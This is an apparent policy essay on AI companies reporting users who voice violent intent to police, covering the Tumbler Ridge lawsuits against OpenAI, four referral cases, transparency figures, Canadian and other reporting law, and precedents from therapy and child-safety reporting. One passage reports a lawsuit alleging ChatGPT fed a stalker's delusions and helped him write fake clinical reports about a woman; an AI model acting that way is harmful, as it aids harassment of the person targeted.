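OpenAI could test its claim that it would now refer the account. It could take the conversations from before the ban, change the names and places, and mix them with a few hundred others that led to bans for violence in the same months. Reviewers who did not know which was which would then apply the new criteria. The new threshold would look good if they referred this account and 5% of the others, but much worse if they referred it along with 60% of the others, because there would be many more referrals to handle.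 Some reviewers might recognise the chats because the case is so famous, so OpenAI would do better to hire people who have not followed the news.

If the plaintiffs are right that investigators recommended a referral, OpenAI could publish how often it overruled such recommendations in 2025, which would be a simpler figure and almost as useful. If it overruled only five, accepting every recommendation would have had almost no downside, but its leaders would have had a much better argument for caution about referrals if it overruled 5,000.

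OpenAI found the second account once it knew Van Rootselaar's name. It could also run the same search for every person whom the police identify as having carried out a mass attack, and publish how many had an account that it had banned but not reported. This would not require looking at the accounts of harmless users.

### The lawsuits

Families of the victims began suing OpenAI in April 2026. That month, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed more suits, which accuse OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The 30 new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30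 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 21 September the province announced its own suit in California. Its attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

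OpenAI had argued that the chats should be sealed because of the RCMP's investigation, a US law on the privacy of electronic communications, and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley found that neither the RCMP nor any provincial body had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the US law applies to ChatGPT.

The legal dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. OpenAI argues that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person", which helps explain why it stresses in its motion that thousands of messages never mention the school or the plaintiffs. The lack of any mention may matter in court, but it matters less for preventing attacks. A warning to West Edmonton Mall would not have protected the school, but a visit to Van Rootselaar's home might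 have, whatever target she had in mind.

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI did not report her to the police because they would have seen how ChatGPT had answered her, which could have exposed the company to lawsuits and hurt its valuation. OpenAI denies this and says that Altman had no part in the decision. Nothing public proves the allegation. But a company that reports a user may also be giving the police evidence against its own product, and that conflict of interest exists whether or not it influenced anyone in June 2025. It is a reason to let someone outside the company see how it makes these decisions.

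Corley is due to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. If she lets the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs will be able to demand internal records, which could show what the reviewers read in June and how often OpenAI overruled its investigators.

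## Users whom AI companies reported to the police

By the end of 2026, at least four cases in which an AI company reported a user to the police had become public in some detail. These cases are useful because the police can check things that a company's reviewers can't, such as whether the user owned a gun or had contacted the intended victim.

### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI published its procedure on 28 April 2026. Software flags a conversation or account, and trained staff review it in context, as described earlier. If the user has broken a rule that carries a ban, OpenAI aims to close all of the user's accounts immediately. The user can appeal.

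OpenAI's reviewers refer cases with signs of serious real-world harm for a deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Since loosening its 2025 threshold, it no longer requires the user to have discussed a target, a means and a time.

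It makes sense to treat banning a user and reporting them to the police as separate decisions, because someone can break the rules without being dangerous. But OpenAI's published procedure leaves out the structured criteria, who makes the final decision and how long each stage may take. An appeal also does little for a user whom OpenAI has reported by mistake, since the police already have the chats.

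Publishing the criteria could teach a careful planner what not to write. However, threat assessors already use published checklists such as TRAP-18, and the users in the four public cases seem to have made little effort to disguise what they wrote.

Anthropic has published less. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, argues that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do with a user's conversations, but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold. Brinsa draws on a study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno of what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say on their websites. Such a study can compare what companies promise, but finding out how they treat a particular chat would require case files.

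### A stalker in Florida

In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach, began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. Court documents quoted in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* (Berrien) show that he later wrote, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month." *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that he planned to wait for his ex-girlfriend with flowers in the car park of her gym, and to shoot her and then himself if she rejected him.

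OpenAI alerted the FBI in May, and the FBI passed two months of Zhou's ChatGPT messages to the county sheriff's office. The handover came about six days before the arrest, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). Officers went to the woman's home to check that she was safe. She had kept the anonymous harassing and threatening messages sent to her, and detectives matched them to the chats using details unique to Zhou, according to Colton's local news report, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026).

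Before the referral, the police apparently had no reason to look for Zhou. His lawyer said he had no criminal record, and Lopez reports that the woman had not gone to the police, because she still had feelings for him and hoped he would not get worse. Without the referral, the police might have learned of him only after he had attacked her.

On 13 August Zhou pleaded guilty to making written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. Colton reports that the judge withheld adjudication, which spared him a formal conviction, and sentenced him to eight years' probation, including two years with a GPS ankle monitor. Zhou must also attend a programme for abusive partners, have a mental health evaluation, and stay away from weapons and from the woman. He had faced up to 25 years in prison. The woman agreed to the plea deal.

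The referral clearly exposed a serious crime that was already under way, but whether it prevented a murder is much less certain. Zhou claimed in the chats to have bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). Lopez writes that Zhou sent the woman photographs of guns, whereas 박 writes that he told ChatGPT he had sent them.

Knowing when Zhou threatened to kill her "by the end of this month" would help show how well OpenAI handled the case. If he wrote the threat in May, the company acted within weeks. If he wrote it in March or April, his deadline passed before the referral, which would mean that OpenAI was slow and that a threat with a deadline is weaker evidence than it looks.

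Zhou's messages contained a target, a means and a time, so they might well have met even OpenAI's old threshold. The case is therefore good evidence for having a referral process, but it is little help in judging whether the looser criteria work.

### A farmer in Brazil

The second case began in June, when OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, and the FBI informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Lopez writes that the farmer wanted to avoid paying child support.

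The authorities held him for 54 days, Rijo reports, and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty. The published accounts mention no weapon, no message to the family and no earlier record, though the investigators may have evidence they have not released.

When a parent writes for two months about killing a child, most people would want somebody to check on the child. The police can do that without jailing the father for almost eight weeks, but OpenAI does not control what they decide. Zhou, who admitted his crimes, spent two days in jail. The harm done by a mistaken referral therefore depends heavily on the country that receives it, and a company with users worldwide should consider that before sending one.

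In October, OpenAI nevertheless linked to a news report about this case to support its claim that referrals help disrupt "violent plots". An arrest followed by a denial is weak support for that claim until a court has heard the evidence.

### Two people who wrote to Claude

One Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned the account and contacted the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Brinsa, citing the San Francisco Standard, writes that the man said he had been joking and that the police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September.

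An Anthropic spokesperson said the safeguards process had worked "as intended". But more than three days is a long time if someone really has bought a rifle and chosen a victim. Anthropic could tell its own security guards about the threat as soon as it knew, while most potential victims, such as an ex-girlfriend in another state, would have had no such protection over the weekend.

Anthropic was also judging a threat against its own staff. It probably understood that threat better than it would one against a stranger, but it also had a personal reason to take it seriously. It would be useful to know whether Anthropic applies the same threshold to threats against strangers.

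Early on a Saturday roughly six weeks later, according to Brinsa, a 30-year-old woman living in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, employees read them, and the company told the police, who arrested her at home.

The woman in Bonita Springs told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Zhou pleaded guilty to a similar charge, but he had also threatened his victim directly, while she apparently wrote her threat only to Claude. If she thought of the chat as private, her words were closer to a violent diary entry than to a threatening letter. Still, the new gun, if she had one, was a good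 reason to check on her.

Cases like hers may also lead other users to keep quiet. Huxiu raises the concern that people who fear monitoring will censor themselves, which would make those who most need help harder to find. The survey of American pupils suggests this is plausible, since about half were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts under monitoring.

### What the police could add to the chats

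| | Zhou | Brazilian farmer | San Francisco man | Bonita Springs woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Target named | Ex-girlfriend | Son and police officers | Anthropic's chief executive | A sheriff's office |
| Evidence beyond the chats | Threats the victim had kept | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Earlier record | None, according to his lawyer | None reported | None reported | None reported |
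| Outcome | Guilty plea, probation | 54 days in custody, denies guilt | No arrest or charge by 4 September | Felony charge |

Zhou's case is the only one of the four in which investigators are publicly known to have found strong evidence outside the chats. These cases can't show what share of referrals are correct, because the other three may yet produce evidence and the four are not a random sample. Reporters mostly hear about a referral when it leads to an arrest, so the public usually never learns of visits in which officers find nothing and leave. The San Francisco case, which became public because a newspaper obtained the police report, could be much more typical than the three arrests.

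All four users named a target, which makes them easier to judge than someone who only says they enjoy thinking about violence. None of the published accounts mentions a request for specialist knowledge. These cases show that a company can detect someone unknown to the police who plainly states a violent intention, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a novice who asks careful questions about explosives.

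### Half of each conversation

The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. In Florida, a deputy who read Zhou's file also noted that it contained Zhou's messages but none of the replies, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The deputy still concluded that the messages showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

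ChatGPT's replies can change what a user's message means. For example, "I'd wait for her in the car park" is fiction if ChatGPT has just asked how a character in a short story would confront his wife, but much more worrying if it has just refused to help plan a murder.

The chatbot's replies can also show who raised a subject. Court records for the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University include both sides of his conversation with ChatGPT. ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that he wrote about feeling that everybody saw him as a bug, and that ChatGPT tried to console him. He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university. The replies show that ChatGPT had not steered him towards the subject in that exchange, which his messages alone might not have made clear.

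In other cases, the chatbot's replies might show that it made things worse. A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write fake clinical reports about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). If that is true, the replies would be evidence against OpenAI, but they would hardly be a reason to think the man less dangerous. Someone may need a visit more urgently if a chatbot has encouraged their delusions.

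The objection is therefore a weak argument against sending officers to check on someone. Zhou's words were alarming regardless of what ChatGPT replied, and his messages to the woman confirmed them. The objection is much stronger when the authorities want to keep someone in jail or convict them based mainly on the chats, as may be happening in Brazil.

Leaving out the model's replies protects very little of a user's privacy, because the user's own messages are usually more private. OpenAI's reviewers read a flagged message with the surrounding conversation because they can misjudge it otherwise, and a police officer without that context is likely to make the same mistakes. The company could send the replies next to each message it passes on and still leave out unrelated conversations for privacy. Sending the replies would also answer any suspicion that the company withholds them to protect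 itself.

### What 200 referrals can and cannot show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. It has at least 800 million weekly users, so that is at most about one referral for every 4 million of them. The company is clearly not reporting everyone who writes something violent. Even if every referral were a mistake, the number of people harmed would be much smaller than the number of pupils whom school software flags.

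OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, along with 146 other requests for content and 620 for information such as account details. In the third quarter, OpenAI made referrals to the police about 14 times as often as governments had made emergency requests. This would be expected if many of the referred users were unknown to the police, since officers can't request data about someone they have never heard of.

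But the 200 referrals may concern fewer than 200 people. In its child safety reporting, OpenAI says that it may submit several reports about one user, and that follow-up reports count towards the total. It has given no such explanation for violence referrals. Rijo also notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats to a particular person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

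Without data on outcomes, the total reveals little about how accurate OpenAI's referrals were. If 100 of the 200 people were planning serious violence, OpenAI's process would be extraordinarily good, but if only two were, police may have visited 198 people over something they would never have done. The total also doesn't show how many dangerous users OpenAI did not refer.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one on the second half of 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". But the company chooses the examples and has not committed to particular figures, so the report could easily end up as a collection of successes. To let outsiders judge the referrals, it would need to give at least:

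- the number of people flagged for possible violence, reviewed by staff, investigated further, banned and referred
- the number of referrals by country and type of threat, with repeat reports about the same person counted separately
- the usual time between the first worrying message and the referral, and the longest
- what the police found, including how often they found nothing or never replied
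- how many people later carried out an attack after OpenAI had flagged them but decided not to refer them.

The fourth item is the hardest to collect and probably the most useful. Arrests are a poor substitute, because an arrest may be based only on the chat that prompted the referral. OpenAI could instead ask the police whether they found a weapon, preparations for an attack or threats to a victim. If the police reported back on 100 representative cases and had found such evidence in 20, the true share would probably lie between 12% and 28%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a fairly good process from one that is nearly always wrong.

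A referral may have been correct even if the police find nothing, since their visit may have changed the person's mind. Evidence of another crime would not prove that the person was planning an attack. Zhou's case would count as detected stalking, but nobody can know whether the referral also prevented a murder. OpenAI would need to report detected crimes separately from prevented attacks, or it would repeat the mistake of the officials who treated admissions of minor security infractions as proof that the polygraph finds spies.

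Some of the missing detail may come out through the courts. Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting, and investigators demanded the company's policies and training materials on threats to others and on reporting crimes, including the dates of any changes. The Florida Attorney General's Office lists materials going back to March 2024 in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. These could show how OpenAI's rules developed, but not how often its reviewers judge cases correctly.

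### The people who read the chats

Pulitzer Center describes a "tiny group" of OpenAI reviewers who have to search through millions of messages. One woman, whom the story calls Sarah, used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living". The woman in Bonita Springs also thought of her chats as a diary, though she apparently didn't expect anyone to read them.

A review team that falls slightly behind each day can soon become dangerously slow. If 10,000 flags arrive each day and the reviewers can read 9,000, then after a month 30,000 would be waiting, and a new flag would wait more than three days. Many attackers plan for longer than that, but the man who blew up the Cybertruck in Las Vegas asked his questions only about five days before the explosion.

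Reading the most alarming conversations first would help, and OpenAI may well do so. But the same kind of software that flags conversations would sort the queue, and it sometimes underestimates how severe a conversation is, so some of the most dangerous ones could be near the back.

Looser referral criteria also make reviewers' decisions harder. A reviewer can quickly check whether someone has named a target, a weapon and a date, but deciding whether a teenager who enjoys violent thoughts might act on them could take hours and still end in doubt. If OpenAI loosened its criteria without hiring more reviewers, the reviewers would have less time for each of these harder decisions.

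### Responses short of the police

OpenAI has also expanded its options for cases where it has too little evidence to call the police. In April it said that it had trained ChatGPT to detect subtle warning signs across long conversations and respond to them more carefully. If the detection is wrong, a harmless user gets an overcautious answer, which is annoying but much less harmful than a police visit.

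*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes further limits that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even if it is available elsewhere. It will not reconstruct an attack, for example by explaining which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of the harm that different attacks caused. People can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims and communities.

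These limits don't depend on judging who is dangerous, so they apply to a new user's first question. They will probably prevent few attacks, since a determined person can look up the details elsewhere, and they will hinder some historians and journalists. Their main benefit may be that ChatGPT no longer helps people who admire mass killers study and rank them.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems to be fixating on violence or seriously harming someone. This could interrupt a first attempt, whereas pausing an account requires several such chats.

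Ending a chat also cuts off further evidence. Zhou's messages convinced the police partly because he kept writing them for two months. But describing a murder to a chatbot night after night may have strengthened his fixation. OpenAI could reduce this conflict by having a person promptly review any chat that ChatGPT ends for this reason, though that would lengthen the reviewers' queue.

#### Teenagers, parents and trusted contacts

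ChatGPT will set stricter limits for teenagers and stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Like Fable 5's first biology filter, this policy blocks harmless users as well as dangerous ones. A 16-year-old who hunts with her family will lose some useful answers, but she can ask her parents.

To apply these limits, OpenAI has to know who is under 18. Its software estimates a user's age from signals such as behaviour and keeps checking as new signals arrive. It presumably works worst on new accounts, which have produced few signals, and a one-off misuser may have a new account. If the software mistakes an adult for a teenager, they can confirm their age through an outside company, Persona, though this means giving up some privacy.

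The existing teen version also may not work well. Three weeks before the announcement, the child safety group Common Sense Media rated it an unacceptable risk after it failed tests in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

Parents can be a better first contact than the police. They may know whether their child can get a gun, has lost a friend or is writing a horror story. Parents who have linked their account to their child's cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, they also get an alert when OpenAI closes the child's account over violence, and the company is working on alerts for when it pauses an account. A mistaken alert will usually lead only to an awkward conversation, so OpenAI can alert parents on much weaker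 evidence than it would need to report the child to the police.

However, alerting parents works only for families that have linked their accounts, and it probably works least well for teenagers whose parents pay little attention. A parent may also be violent or be the person the teenager wants to hurt. OpenAI would need to consider that before sending an alert, although it may have little information to judge by.

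OpenAI announced in April that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user might need support. This seems better suited to someone at risk of suicide than to someone planning an attack. Zhou, for example, would have been unlikely to choose someone who might warn his ex-girlfriend. But a lonely user who named a friend during a bad month and later became violent might still have that friend listed, and the friend could call them the same evening OpenAI sent the notification.

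## Whether companies should be required to report users

OpenAI and Anthropic made the referrals described so far voluntarily. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia asked Canada's federal government to require such reports. The federal government has instead proposed guidelines on when a company should contact the police, which would leave the decision with the company.

### What Canada's bill would require

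The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media services and chatbots. Four of its sections are most relevant when a user talks about killing someone.

| Section | What it would require |
|---|---|
| 17 | The commission must issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, what to send and how |
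| 51 | If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone, the chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans |
| 52 | The company must take any further steps that regulations set for such situations |
| 58 | The company must give the commission its criteria for notifying the police, if it has any, and the number of times it did so |

The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is low, because reasonable suspicion in Canadian law requires only a reasonable possibility, in this case of a risk. The section doesn't mention a target, a date or imminent danger, so Van Rootselaar's messages about enjoying violent thoughts might well have qualified, but so might many harmless conversations. The commission could narrow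 the threshold, since it would choose the circumstances in which companies should report, and it would have to take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

A company that ignored the guidelines would apparently not break its duty to act responsibly, because the bill defines that duty as compliance with a list of other sections. But people suing after an attack could cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Section 52 might also allow later regulations to require reporting.

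The bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can't end a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill unless software checks what every user types. Section 51 therefore requires a kind of monitoring, although companies don't have to share the results with anyone outside.

That section may be the most useful part of the bill for one-off misuse, because it applies to a new user's first message and a false alarm does little harm. But it could overwhelm crisis services. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If ChatGPT had 10 million weekly users in Canada and the same share showed these signs, it would direct 15,000 people a week to a human being.

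The guidelines would do little about novice hackers. Writing ransomware rarely creates a risk of death or serious injury, so the guidelines would not cover a case like Ryuki Hayashi's. They also name only the RCMP as the recipient of reports, but cities such as Toronto and Montreal have their own police, so the RCMP would need to pass on reports about people there.

As of 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Cheng reported for Reuters that officials said in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. At that pace, the guidelines would not exist until about the end of 2028.

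### What companies may already tell the police

Canada's current privacy law (in a copy published by Proteus Cyber) lets a company disclose personal information to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company must then tell the user about the disclosure in writing without delay.

Bill C-36, a separate privacy bill, would let a company give information to a government body on its own initiative if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that someone has committed or is about to commit. The text published by the Parliament of Canada uses the word "may", so companies would not be required to report. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, describes the rules on disclosure to government as unchanged from the existing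 law. The bill was still before Parliament in mid-September, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026).

The two bills may conflict. Bill C-34's guidelines could recommend a report when a company merely suspects a risk, while this part of Bill C-36 requires grounds to believe that an offence is at least about to happen. A teenager who enjoys thinking about massacres but has no plan could meet only the lower standard, and might not count as an emergency either. Bill C-36 also permits disclosures that the law requires, but a guideline about what a company "should" do is probably not a legal requirement. Parliament could resolve the conflict by stating that a company may make any report the guidelines recommend.

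In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose a user's communications to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure, but doesn't compel it to do so. It is unclear whether the act covers chatbots, as the California judge's ruling on the Tumbler Ridge chats showed. If it doesn't, federal law places even fewer restrictions on what AI companies may tell the police.

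Newer state laws on companion chatbots don't seem to change this. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, New York's law has no reporting requirement, while California's requires annual reports from July 2027. Those reports go to the state, cover how a company handles crises, and don't identify users to the police. An analysis for a California Assembly committee describes another bill that would require a chatbot to stop replying after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed it and documented what to do. The bill would require human review but leave any further action to the company's own policy.

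The European Union has the closest thing to a general duty to report. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The act defines hosting as storing information at a user's request. A chatbot that saves conversations might fit that definition, although legislators had services such as social networks and web hosts in mind. If it does, European law already imposes the duty that Canada's government left out of its bill. The act also forbids governments to impose a general obligation to monitor, so the duty would begin only once a company knew about a threat.

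### Therapists and the duty to protect

People who want AI companies to have a duty to report users often compare the companies to therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

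In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. In 1980 the same court declined to extend the duty to threats with no specific target. That case involved a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood but had not said which one. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states' rules vary, and some permit a warning but don't require one.

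The comparison with an AI company is weak. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant and can arrange another appointment or a hospital stay. Courts can also judge the therapist's decision against professional standards. A company's reviewer has only the text and no accepted standard for reading it. A company would also make far more mistakes at the same error rate. If one person in 1,000 were wrongly judged dangerous, a therapist who saw 1,000 patients over a career would give about one mistaken warning, while a company with 800 million users would make 800,000 mistakes.

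But the comparison with clinicians is stronger once trained staff have read a conversation. By then the company has singled out the user, and it may be the only organisation that knows what the person wrote. Chatbots also make it easy to confide, and a user who is told that nobody will know has some of the same reasons to speak freely as a patient. It seems reasonable to expect a company to act carefully once its own specialists have concluded that someone is dangerous, even if they have never met that person.

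OpenAI's defence in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits suggests that a duty modelled on California's rule might have made little difference there. Reporting someone is also not always enough. In the original case, the psychologist told the police, but they made the wrong judgement after meeting Poddar in person.

### Child abuse images as a precedent

Technology companies must already report one kind of material. Under US law, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Large providers can be fined up to $1 million for repeatedly and knowingly failing to report. Canada also has a mandatory reporting law, which Bill C-34 would leave in place.

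The US law requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it. One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. If the government ordered a company to search everyone's messages, a court could treat the company as the government's agent and throw out the evidence. A similar concern arises in Canada. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on that bill's constitutional effects, lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill bears on.

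If searches are voluntary, a company can avoid a duty to report by not looking. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC, while Google made about 1.5 million. Google is very unlikely to have had 5,000 times as much child sexual abuse material. Apple encrypts many of its users' messages and had dropped a plan to scan their photos. A duty to report violent users could lead to similarly uneven reporting, since an AI company with no reviewers would have much less to report than OpenAI.

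OpenAI made 126,597 child safety reports between January and June 2026. At its third-quarter rate, it would make about 400 referrals over violence in six months, or roughly one for every 300 child safety reports. The child safety figure shows that an AI company can report on a large scale, but reporting child safety cases is a very different task from referring cases over violence.

Much of the material is already known, so software can find copies by hash-matching. Suppose that one uploaded image in 100,000 is a known abuse image, and the software wrongly matches one harmless image in a billion. The software would then make about 10,000 correct matches for every mistake, the reverse of the ratio for the violence classifier in the earlier example.

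Possessing the image is also usually a crime in itself, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next. By contrast, a message about killing an ex-girlfriend matters mostly as evidence of an act that may never happen. No one can compile a list of such messages for software to match, because the same sentence may come from someone planning a murder or someone writing a novel.

New images are harder to judge correctly because context matters. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Kashmir Hill, The New York Times, 2022) describes a case from February 2021. A father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them, and Google reported him. Police obtained his searches, location history, messages and files, and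 concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator had trouble reaching him because Google had shut down his email and phone service. Google refused to restore his account even after the police had cleared him.

A human reviewer looked at the photos before Google reported him but couldn't see the nurse's request, so human review doesn't prevent all such mistakes. A person reading one alarming chat often lacks the context that would explain it, too.

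Many reports are also of little use to the police. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in 2022 that Irish police received 4,192 reports through NCMEC in 2020 and confirmed about one in five as child abuse material. Some of the others contained too little information to judge, so they can't all be counted as mistakes by the companies. Reports about users' intentions would probably be useful even less often than these reports about images.

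### The dispute over compulsory reports

British Columbia's government wants companies to be required to report violent content to the police. Niki Sharma, its attorney general at the time, welcomed Bill C-34 but objected that it lacked this requirement, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She said Marc Miller, the federal culture minister, had told her his government preferred guidelines. The province's premier, David Eby, has called it unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to report. Victims' families are seeking a similar result in court. A ruling that OpenAI had a duty to warn would push every AI company to report more.

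Miller has said that OpenAI made "an egregious human error". If he means that its staff misapplied a good rule, guidelines on thresholds would do little to prevent a repeat. The guidelines would help much more if the rule itself was bad, and OpenAI's decision to loosen it suggests that it was.

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante (2026) argues for a legal duty to report users. The piece appears on the website of CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic that doesn't necessarily share the author's view. Giansante argues that companies will tend to do nothing if they set their own thresholds and face no consequences for mistakes, and points out that banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report dangerous patients. A ban on young users, which some local business groups want, would not determine what a company must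 do about a dangerous adult.

She is right that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own threshold, particularly when a report may expose its product's failures. The comparison with health professionals is weaker, because Canadian law often allows them to report without requiring it. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a man's plan to kill. The court's three factors are whether the risk is to a clearly identifiable person or group, whether it is serious and whether it is imminent. This test is closer to OpenAI's old threshold than to the one in Bill C-34.

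The comparison with banks is also less encouraging than it looks, because banks verify who their customers are and still report a great many innocent ones. Előd Takáts showed why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank that is fined for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer will report so many people that investigators struggle to find the useful reports.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company. It saves money by reporting a user whenever:

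Chance that the user attacks × penalty for not reporting > cost of making the report

If the penalty for failing to report an attacker were $10 million and a report cost $100, a company would report anyone with more than a one in 100,000 chance of attacking. Nearly all those people would be harmless. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits already create some of this pressure, since companies now know that families may sue them for failing to report an attacker, while a harmless user whom the police visit will rarely sue. A law could reduce the pressure by protecting companies that follow a sound process and decide in good faith not to report.

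Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes requiring companies to report users. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he distinguishes rules about what a chatbot tells people from rules that make a company monitor what people tell the chatbot. He would require companies to publish their standards for contacting the police and how many reports they make each year. If those standards proved too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones.

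Geist (2026) also warns that a duty to report would be hard to confine to chatbots, because it is difficult to see how a message to a chatbot differs from the same words in a search query, text message or email. A chatbot does differ from email, because its owner produces the reply and may be helping with the plan. It differs much less from a search engine, particularly now that search engines answer questions with AI.

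He also recalls that in 2021 Canada's government suggested requiring platforms to report to the police within tight deadlines, and that critics objected that platforms would report too much lawful speech. The government didn't go ahead. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told 620 CKRM that Canada could pass a reporting law but that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable".

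Geist's weakest claim is that OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them, because a company can perfectly follow a bad process. Publishing the process would let others criticise it before an attack, but only if the published version had enough detail to show what reviewers would do with a real case.

Bill C-34 is closer to Geist's proposal than to British Columbia's. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, had also urged Miller to make companies disclose their thresholds. The bill doesn't require companies to report what the police found after each notification, and OpenAI's figures don't include this either. The RCMP would be better placed to report it, and the committee could add a requirement that it do so. Accredited researchers could request some of the companies' data, but not the content of chats, which they would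 need to compare attackers' words with other users'.

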